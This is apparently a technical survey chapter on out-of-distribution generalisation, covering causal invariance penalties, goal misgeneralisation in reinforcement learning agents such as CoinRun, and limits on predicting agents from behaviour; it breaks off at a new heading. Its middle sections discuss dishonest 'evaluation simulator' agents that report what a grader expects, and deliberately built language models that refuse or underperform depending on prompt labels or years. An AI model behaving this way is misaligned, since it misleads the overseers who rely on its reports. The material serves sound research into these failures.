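Real images can have several spurious attributes, each with its own relation to the label. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) describes these cases with one "canonical" graph. In this graph, stable features $X_c$ cause the label $Y$, and $X_c$ and the attributes together produce the input. Each attribute $A$ belongs to one of four types.

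| Type of shift | Why $A$ and $Y$ are related | Condition that $X_c$ satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | They are not | $X_c\perp A$ and $X_c\perp A\mid Y$ |
| Causal | $Y$ causes $A$ | $X_c\perp A\mid Y$ |
| Confounded | Something else causes both | $X_c\perp A$ |
| Selected | Both affect which examples enter the data | $X_c\perp A\mid Y$ |

The stable features cause the label in every row, but the conditions still differ. Choosing a penalty therefore requires knowing how the attribute came to be associated with the label, as well as the causal direction between the features and the label. If the distribution of $X_c$ differs between environments, for example because more women visit one hospital, these conditions are valid only if they also hold the environment fixed.

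No single condition of this kind is valid for every type of shift (Kaur and colleagues, Theorem 3.1). Any method that always enforces the same condition will therefore, for some graph and training set, fail to produce a predictor with equal risk across environments. This is true even when there is only one attribute (Corollary 3.2). The proof compares the rows of the table, then uses an earlier theorem that any condition that $X_c$ satisfies is necessary for equal risk when the relation between $A$ and $Y$ changes.

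The theorem needs a small qualification, because a predictor that always gives the same output satisfies every such condition, and its risk is the same everywhere if the label frequencies are the same everywhere. The main problem with the wrong condition is that it can exclude the predictors that make good use of $X_c$, as both columns of the film and votes example show.

### Choosing the penalty from the graph

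Kaur and colleagues propose causally adaptive constraint minimisation (CACM). The user states the type of each attribute or supplies a full causal graph. CACM derives the independence conditions the graph implies for $X_c$, adds an MMD penalty for each, and trains as usual.

They first compared the conditional and marginal penalties on synthetic "slab" data. One input is a number between 0 and 1, and the band it falls into determines the label, apart from noise and, in one version, a confounder. The other input is a spurious attribute with a simpler, linear relation to the label. The conditional penalty worked better when the shift was causal or selected, and the marginal penalty worked better when it was confounded. On the causal version, CACM had 89.3% test accuracy, compared with 73.3% for ERM and 79.9% for the best of fourteen other methods.

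The main experiments used handwritten digits, photographs of toys, and Waterbirds. The causal attributes were colour, lighting and background, respectively, and the attributes independent of the label were rotation, camera angle and weather. The Waterbirds figures are accuracies on the worst group.

| Attributes that shift | ERM | Best other method | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
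| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: camera angle | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Toys: both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Birds: background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Part of CACM's lead comes from extra information, since on the digits and toys it received colour and lighting labels that the other methods did not have. When only rotation or camera angle changed, all methods had the same information and CACM had essentially no advantage. On the birds, when only the background shifted, the other methods also had background labels, and CACM still led by 6 points. But the runner-up there, DANN, enforces marginal independence, which is the wrong condition for a causal attribute, so the ranking of existing methods doesn't follow the theory closely.

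A better test keeps the information the same and changes only the condition. For toys under different lighting, Kaur and colleagues obtained these results:

| What the penalty holds fixed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7% |
| Environment | 76.2% |
| Label | 79.7% |
| Label and environment | 85.4% |

Holding the environment fixed matters here because each environment contained different toys. On digits, where every environment drew from the same distribution, holding it fixed raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%. All four penalties did better than ERM, so a mismatched penalty can still be useful at a moderate weight. But as the weight increased, accuracy fell below 40% with the penalty that held only the environment fixed and stayed about the same with the correct one. The weights were chosen using validation data from the test distribution, which someone facing an unknown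 shift would not have.

### Learning the structure first

CACM requires the user to know the type of each attribute. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is often easier than knowing the whole causal graph, because people know how they collected the data. In Waterbirds, for instance, the creators chose each background to fit the bird. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label, but observed data generally cannot distinguish the other three types unless the environments are labelled, the attributes are fully recorded, the stable features have the same distribution in every environment, and all the attributes are of one type.

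More recent methods try to select the structure automatically. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) still takes the anti-causal structure as given. The method of Behnam and Wang extends it to three candidate structures. For a representation $\phi(X)$ and an environment label $E$, these correspond to

$$\phi(X)\perp E\mid Y,\qquad Y\perp E\mid\phi(X),\qquad \phi(X)\perp E.$$

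The method measures how strongly the current representation violates each condition. During training, it gradually concentrates the penalty on the condition that the representation violates least. This should find the true structure if a representation that predicts well can satisfy only that structure's condition.

That premise assumes that one of the three structures is correct and that the environment does not directly change how the input and label are related. It also assumes that the data are faithful to the graph and that the environments differ enough to make all three conditions testable. On synthetic anti-causal data with three environments, the method chose correctly in 68% of runs with 500 examples and 95% with 5,000. For another of the structures, it chose correctly 71.5% of the time with two environments, 89% with three and 97% with five.

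Its results on coloured digits are less convincing. Behnam and Wang report 45.2% test accuracy, against 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM, and they say IRM does badly because it enforces the wrong condition. But there are only two labels, so 45.2% is worse than random guessing. Shape and label also have the same joint distribution in both training environments, so a representation of shape satisfies all three conditions, including IRM's. The premise that only one condition is achievable is therefore false on this benchmark, and IRM's low score must have some other cause, such as the difficulty of training it.

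The method includes a check on its assumptions. Behnam and Wang applied it to PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three styles at a time. The method selected one structure for two of the four splits and a different one for the other two. A permutation test rejected even the best-fitting condition in every split, so they treat the selected structure as the closest of the three candidates rather than the true one.

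*Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) tries to do without separate environments. It resamples a single dataset to create several with different distributions. It then looks for a set of variables such that the distribution of $X$ (here any one variable) conditional on that set barely changes across the resampled datasets, and takes the set to be the direct causes of $X$. The test needs the resampled distributions to vary enough, and the fast search relies on the graph having few arrows. Resampling adds no information, so any preference between observationally equivalent graphs has to come from the method's assumptions.

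## Why training success does not fix an agent's objective

The predictors discussed so far only label inputs. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which takes actions, to earn more reward, a number that the designers' program returns after each step. Like a predictor, an agent can come to depend on a spurious feature. The result can be worse than a wrong label, because the agent may act skilfully towards something its designers never wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it on.

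### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a coin at the far right is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

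The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline that ignores the coin.

The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to move right, since the coin always lay next to a wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Its critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to those values. From the same levels, the network that chooses actions had thus learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value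 getting to the wall.

Placing coins randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue the coin far more reliably at test, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped more. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins evenly over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### Two reward programs, one set of levels

With little change, the two-world pattern also applies to goals. Suppose that the designers' program rewards getting the coin in World 1 and reaching the end of the level in World 2, and that either event ends the level. In every training level the coin is at the end, so the two programs give the same rewards whatever the agent does. Any training method therefore produces the same agents with the same probabilities in both worlds.

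At test time, the coin is halfway along. Each attempt can earn a reward of 1 in at most one of the two worlds, so the agent's expected rewards across them add up to at most 1. Its expected reward is therefore at most 1/2 in at least one world, even though another agent would always earn 1 there.

Here the coin is the stable feature and the position is the spurious one. The designers wrote "coin" in their program, so it specifies a reward wherever the coin is. But training uses only the rewards the program returned on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralisation is unavoidable in such levels if the training method's biases don't match what the designers intended.

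Unlike a classifier, an agent can fail in its competence and its goal separately. To distinguish the two failures, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's recorded actions: that it was pursuing some goal, perhaps imperfectly, or that it was following a fixed rule from observations to actions. If the first explanation is more probable but the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

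They checked this on artificial paths through a grid. The probability of the first explanation was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that moved at random until it met a memorised route. This definition is only partly formal because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

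Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a more complete formal version. They describe the environment with a causal graph that includes the agent's decisions and its utility. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ some other objective, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of distributions used in training. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. They define three terms:

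- The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if the two have the same optimal policies under every distribution in $\mathcal{S}$.
- $\tilde U$ substantially diverges from $U$ if, under some possible distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ is very suboptimal for $U$.
- An agent goal misgeneralises if it is optimal for $U$ under every distribution in $\mathcal{S}$, but on new distributions it is optimal for some $\tilde U$ and very suboptimal for $U$.

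Their Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent optimal for $U$ throughout training. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the agent it outputs may goal misgeneralise.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ under every distribution. The ambiguity makes this agent optimal for $U$ in training too, so the strategy may output it. But because the objectives diverge, the agent performs very badly on $U$ under some new distribution.

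In CoinRun, $U$ is getting the coin and $\tilde U$ is reaching the end. An agent needs to know how the game works to pursue either goal, so that knowledge doesn't determine which one it pursues. Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents takes the utility function as given, so it doesn't rule out an agent that has learned the whole causal model and pursues $\tilde U$.

### Honest answers and expected answers

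Friedl and colleagues developed these definitions to study how to train an AI system to report what it believes when people can't check the answer. They call an answer honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable.

In their example, an agent judges whether code is correct, and a human engineer supplies the training labels. Two policies are possible. An honest agent reports whether it believes the code is correct, while an "evaluation simulator" reports what the engineer would conclude. The table covers the case where the agent can recognise every bug and predict the engineer's verdict.

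| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a subtle bug | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of code, every label is right and both agents earn full reward. Theorem 5.2 covers this case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training distributions but does under some other distribution. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training may then output the evaluation simulator. The proof applies Lemma 1, with true answers as one objective and agreement with the evaluator as the other.

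Theorem 5.1 covers training data that include the third kind of code. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. For example, if the engineer approves 80% of the snippets that have a certain bug, answering "correct" for those snippets earns a reward 80% of the time, and answering "incorrect" only 20%. If the engineer missed the bug in only 30% of cases, at random, "incorrect" would still be the better answer, so occasional random errors like these do no harm here.

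These two theorems describe different failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Theorem 5.1 describes misspecification, because the reward favours the wrong answer. In Theorem 5.2, all the rewards given in training are right, so the failure is misgeneralisation.

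Theorem 5.1 also needs more support than its statement suggests. Showing that the simulator is dishonest requires showing that it believes the code is wrong. Friedl and colleagues derive this belief from Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires near-optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions. An agent that is optimal only on the training distributions might have no accurate belief about the bug.

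### What "may" means in Lemma 1

Lemma 1 shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Its main premise is that training may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, including bad ones. Friedl and colleagues define indifference between two agents to mean that "for all the developers know" the algorithm may output either. So the premise is partly about the developers' ignorance, and better knowledge of the training method could make it false.

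They omit this condition from their abstract, where they state that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. That claim doesn't follow from their theorems, because a strategy can judge an agent purely by its behaviour and still use a network or an algorithm that strongly favours honest agents.

The two-world argument also does not establish which world is the real one. A method that always selects objects over positions as goals will succeed if the designers want the coin and fail if they want the end of the level. To predict the outcome in an actual case, we need to know which goal the method selects when both earn the same reward.

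Researchers can directly estimate the probability that Lemma 1 leaves out by training many agents on ambiguous levels, with different random seeds, and measuring what share pursue each goal on levels where the goals differ. A single agent's success or failure is weak evidence. It also helps to change the network and to swap which feature the designers want, as Lin and colleagues did with coloured digits, since a method can succeed just because its bias happens to match the task.

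Experiments of this kind show strong biases, but the biases differ between experiments. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents, in one or two stages, to reach objects in mazes and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Both studies used image-processing networks and the same training algorithm, so apparently small differences in the set-up can reverse the preference.

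Brown and Young found fairly orderly preferences. They gave each object a score for each agent, and in 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit them, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Goals from the first training stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences. They also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Methods like this could replace the developers' ignorance in Lemma 1 with a forecast, though so far only for small mazes.

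Biases can also matter when the rewards are not tied. In another maze from Langosco and colleagues, the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. They gradually enlarged the region where it could appear, so that going to the corner was no longer optimal in training, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Lemma 1 doesn't cover this case, because the two goals no longer have the same optimal policies, so failures occur in more cases than the lemma implies.

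### How training amplifies an initial preference

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse what reinforcement learning does to a tie. In their simplified model, an agent follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, and training changes only these probabilities, by gradient ascent on a softmax. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the maximum reward $r^*$, and $\bar r$ is the current average reward, then

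$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r).$$

The right side is positive as long as $w_i>w_j$ and some policies still earn less than $r^*$. Training therefore widens the lead of the more probable policy, even though both policies earn the same reward.

As an example not taken from the paper, suppose an untrained agent goes for the coin 30% of the time, goes for the end of the level 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both goals earn a reward of 1 in training. By the time training has cut failures to 1%, the agent goes for the coin about 82% of the time and for the end about 17%. If the starting percentages for the two goals were swapped, the agent would instead go for the end about 82% of the time and for the coin about 17%.

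Barzdukas and colleagues also demonstrated a generalisation failure in the language model Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to imitate two characters who answer multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses when it begins with "Distribution: B", and Bob does the opposite. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning only on prompts labelled A, rewarding correct answers.

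| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with label A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with label B | 40% | 0% |

The model had come to answer almost always as Alice. It could still answer the questions, since they were identical under both labels. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect, and three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

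The researchers acknowledge that they built this failure in, so it shows that reinforcement learning can produce such a result but not how often it does. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when two characters earn equal reward. Alice earns more than Bob because he refuses under label A, and the mixture contained no third character who answers under both labels. Such a character would have tied with Alice in training, and by the equation above, the initial shares would have influenced which of them won.

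There is some evidence of unintended biases. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent always succeeded when it had to collect a key to open a door on the way to its goal, but goal-like objects that served no purpose also systematically influenced its behaviour. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

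### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Training success doesn't reveal an agent's goal, and watching the agent more closely may not either. Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, has its own identification problems.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start with an observer who knows a person's complete policy $\pi$ and wants to split it into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$.

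They prove that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one can always choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. Three absurd pairs are especially easy to construct:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs $\pi$ regardless.
- The person gets a reward for each action that $\pi$ prescribes, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
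- The person gets a penalty for each of those actions, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A short program can compute $\pi$ from the simplest compatible pair, and another can turn $\pi$ into any of the absurd pairs, so the absurd pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Similarly, replacing $(p,R)$ with a planner that does the reverse and a reward of $-R$ adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether someone loves or hates a thing. These results assume a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human biases is much more complex than the absurd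 pairs. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's whole policy, which is enough to predict what the agent will do in every situation. It isn't enough to serve a person's preferences, because that requires knowing which of the person's actions were mistakes. The CoinRun problem is different and simpler, because the agent's behaviour on the training levels left out the situations in which the goals conflict.

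Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, remove the problem of irrationality by assuming a known planner, such as one that always acts optimally. They then work out which changes to the reward function leave behaviour the same. The best-known is potential shaping, which picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

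$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma<1$ discounts later rewards. When one adds up the discounted rewards, the new terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This is true in any environment, which makes potential shaping harmless.

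Their Theorem 3.2 describes all the reward functions that have the same optimal policies as $R$ in a given environment. $R'$ is one of them exactly when some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R'(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\bigr]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under $R$. One can thus assign each state almost any value, provided that the originally optimal actions achieve it and all others fall short.

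Some of these changes greatly affect what an agent does when its environment shifts. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.2 or open a door, and in training the door leads to room A or room B with equal probability. One goal gives 1 for room A and 0 for room B. Another gives $-9$ for room A and 10 for room B. Opening the door is worth 0.5 on average under both goals, so an agent with either goal always opens it. If the door now leads to room A 90% of the time, opening it is worth 0.9 under the first goal and $-7.1$ under the second, so only the agent with the first goal still opens it. Both rooms were common in training, just as every input was common in the two-bit example.

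Skalse and colleagues prove a general version in Theorem 4.2. For any choice of average rewards for the states and actions whose consequences differ between training and use, some reward function produces those averages in the new setting and fits the training behaviour equally well. The result requires that rewards can depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues add that observing behaviour in several environments can reduce the ambiguity about the reward function.

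### Training on levels where the goals differ

If the designers know how to reward both cases, they can make training distinguish between the two goals by including levels where the goals conflict. But such levels may be rare, and the designers may not know which ones they are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how a training method can find them.

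A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than $C$ of the achievable true reward. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a larger share $\beta$ in deployment. Total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

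Ordinary training only approximately maximises the average reward. By Theorem 1, if training stops within $\epsilon$ of the maximum and $\alpha\le\epsilon$, it may return a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and loses more than $\beta C$ in use. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. For example, training can't rule out this policy when $\alpha=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.02$. If $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, the policy loses more than 0.72 in use.

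At $\alpha=0$, training cannot identify the true goal, so even perfect training could return the wrong one. For positive $\alpha$, a policy with exactly the maximum average reward would pursue the true goal wherever the levels require it, so the theorem describes a limitation of approximate training.

Their alternative is to minimise the agent's largest regret, or shortfall from the best achievable reward, on any level. An adversary picks the levels on which the agent currently has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. They assume that the policy can see which level it is in, so an ideal policy has zero regret everywhere. By Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of that ideal has regret of at most $\epsilon$ on every mixture of levels, including any it meets in use after a shift.

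The experiments used three small mazes. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent needed keys to open chests, and training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

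In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training levels. The most robust method kept a collection of high-regret levels and altered them to create more. It worked in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, when given the exact maximum reward achievable on each level. In practice that maximum is unknown, and when the method used the highest reward seen so far instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the key maze. This was probably because agents rarely achieved a high reward on levels with few chests, which made their regret there look small. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the alterations could create some.

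These results assume that the designers can train on the distinguishing levels the adversary finds, and that the reward is correct on those levels. In a maze, the program can check whether the agent has reached the cheese. In the code example, snippets with subtle bugs would distinguish an honest agent from one that imitates the engineer, but the engineer gives the wrong reward on those snippets. An evaluation simulator would have no regret under the engineer's reward, so regret would not lead the adversary to pick them.

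Retraining on newly available cases also doesn't necessarily correct an agent's behaviour on other cases. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose behaviour depended on the year in the prompt. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. This model was also deliberately constructed, but it shows that a round of training can correct a model on the cases in that round without correcting it on others.

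When nobody can label the cases that separate the two solutions, developers have to assume which one training will favour. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that explains data instead of pursuing goals, and whose training objective has a single optimal solution. They expect its prior, the initial weighting of possible theories, to favour honest theories. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to such systems. A single optimum removes the tie, but it is the honest solution only if the prior favours honesty. Training data that fit both solutions equally well can't show whether the prior does.

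## How far observed behaviour limits what an agent may do elsewhere

Data that fit several explanations can still exclude many others. In the earlier example, two fair bits, $X$ and $Y$, agree 80% of the time. If someone sets $X$ to 1, $Y$ will be 1 in 80% of cases if $X$ causes $Y$, but in 50% if $Y$ causes $X$. A hidden common cause would allow other percentages, but only between 40% and 90%. Both bits are already 1 in 40% of cases, and setting $X$ to 1 changes nothing there. $Y$ could change only in the 50% of cases where $X$ was 0, and it could be 1 in anywhere from none to all of those.

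Statisticians call this partial identification. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) describes it as finding the range of values a causal quantity can take across all models that fit the data and the assumed causal structure. The economist Charles Manski published an early version in 1990, and *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) reports uses in econometrics, epidemiology and AI. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply it to an agent whose internal model of the world nobody can inspect. They ask which decisions the agent might make after a shift, given everything an observer saw before the shift.

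### The agent's internal model

Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent acts as if it had a structural causal model $\widehat M$ and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The agent need not literally store such a model. Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents gives this assumption some theoretical support, as does *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which proves that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

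An agent is grounded in an environment if its model $\widehat M$ correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. Formally, $\widehat P_d(V)=P_d(V)$ for each decision $d$, where $V$ contains all the observed variables. These include the utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1. A grounded agent can still be wrong about how these variables affect one another. The observer knows $P_d(V)$ for every $d$ but doesn't know $\widehat M$.

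For a shift $\sigma$ and a context $c$ (the information the agent has when it decides), the preference gap between decisions $d$ and $d^*$ is

$$\Delta_{d>d^*}=\mathbb{E}_{\widehat M}[Y\mid do(\sigma,d),c]-\mathbb{E}_{\widehat M}[Y\mid do(\sigma,d^*),c].$$

If this is positive under every model that fits the observations, the agent will not choose $d^*$. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. When there are only two decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

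### Two internal models of the same treatments

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure $Z$ is at level 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody observes. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment works at each blood pressure level. It must now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

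The table shows two internal models, A and B, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. Both models give the same outcomes without the drug.

| Type | $Z$ without drug | Treatments 0 and 1, without drug | With drug, model A | With drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
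| 5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.4 |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and one with model B would choose treatment 0. No amount of data from patients without the drug could show which model the AI has.

The observations still limit what the agent can believe. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Treatment 0 works for one of these types and treatment 1 works for both, so their success rates with the drug are at least 0.2 and 0.4. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and the data contain no outcomes for them at level 1, so each treatment could work for all of them or none. The success rate with the drug is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0, and between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1.

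The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 can thus be as low as $0.4-0.8=-0.4$, its value under model B. The gap in favour of treatment 0 can be as low as $0.2-1=-0.8$. Neither model in the table gives this value, but a third model does, in which the drug makes treatment 1 work and treatment 0 fail for types 2, 3 and 5. Since both minimums are negative, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The data rule out only the most extreme gaps, which could otherwise have reached $-1$.

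### When the observations rule out a decision

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues generalises this calculation to any shift that fixes some variables at $z$. Among the observed cases where the agent makes decision $d$, let $q_d$ be the share with both $z$ and context $c$, let $u_d$ be the average utility in that share, and let $s_d$ be the share without $z$. A grounded agent is weakly predictable in context $c$ exactly when some pair of decisions satisfies

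$$\frac{u_d\,q_d}{q_d+s_d}\;>\;\frac{u_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+s_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+s_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the lowest expected utility that $d$ can have under any model that fits the data, and the right side is the highest that $d^*$ can have. If the inequality fails for every $d$, one can build a model in which $d^*$ gets its highest value and all other decisions get their lowest, so the agent could still choose $d^*$.

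The condition is easiest to meet when $z$ was already common in training. Suppose there is no context and the decision doesn't affect how often $z$ occurs. Let $p$ be the frequency of $z$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average utilities of $d$ and $d^*$ in those cases. The condition then becomes

$$a-b>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If $p\le\tfrac12$, no difference in utility is large enough. In the medical example, $a=1$ and $b=0.5$ at level 1, so $p$ would have to exceed $\tfrac23$, but $p$ is 0.4.

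Rare contexts make prediction harder. With the same $a$ and $b$ and $p=0.9$, the preference gap is at least 0.35 when there is no context. In a context that covers a tenth of the cases with $z$, the minimum falls to about $-0.29$. This is because the 10% of cases without $z$ might all end up in this context once someone fixes $z$, and they would then outnumber the cases with data.

### More environments and vaguer shifts

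Theorem 2 covers an agent grounded in several environments, where each environment already fixes some of the variables that the new shift will fix. The observer computes the limits from each environment, then compares the tightest lower limit for $d$ with the tightest upper limit for $d^*$. These limits are never looser than those from the unaltered environment alone.

For example, suppose the new setting fixes both blood pressure and diet. In ordinary data, 40% of patients have both target values. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the minimum gap in favour of treatment 1 is $-0.4$, as before. Suppose we also have data from a clinic that puts everyone on the target diet, and 80% of its patients then have the target blood pressure. Among these patients, the treatments have the same success rates as before. In the new setting, treatment 1 must therefore work for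 at least 80% of all patients, and treatment 0 for at most $40\%+20\%=60\%$. The minimum gap is now 0.2, which rules out treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues state the condition in Theorem 2 as exact, but they prove this only for two environments that each fix some of the variables. Adding data collected without fixing any variables can tighten the limits. Suppose 20% of patients naturally have both the target diet and the target blood pressure, and recover. When only the diet is fixed at its target, 40% have the target blood pressure and recover. When only the blood pressure is fixed at its target, 40% have the target diet and recover. In a causal model without cycles, these two groups overlap only in the original 20%, so at least 60% must recover when both are fixed. The better of the two separate limits is only 40%.

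At the opposite extreme, the form of the shift is unknown. By Theorem 3, if the agent learns only that the mechanism behind some variables has changed, the preference gap can be anything from $-1$ to 1, whatever the data. In the medical example, the change might give every patient the blood pressure level they did not have before. The data contain no outcomes for patients at that other level, so the agent could believe that treatment 1 now works for everyone and treatment 0 for no one, or the reverse.

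Theorem 4 assumes that the agent and the observer know how often each context occurs in the new setting. In the example, an older population has blood pressure level 1 in 90% of cases. For patients at that level, Bellot and colleagues obtain minimum gaps of $-0.55$ in favour of treatment 1 and $-1$ in favour of treatment 0. They note that this bound is not tight in general. A direct count tightens the second one. If all patients were at level 1, treatment 0 would fail for at most 80 of every 100. So it must work for at least 10 of the 90 who are at that level, or 11%. Treatment 1 can't work for more than 100%, so the gap is at least $-0.89$.

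### Fairness and harm by the agent's own lights

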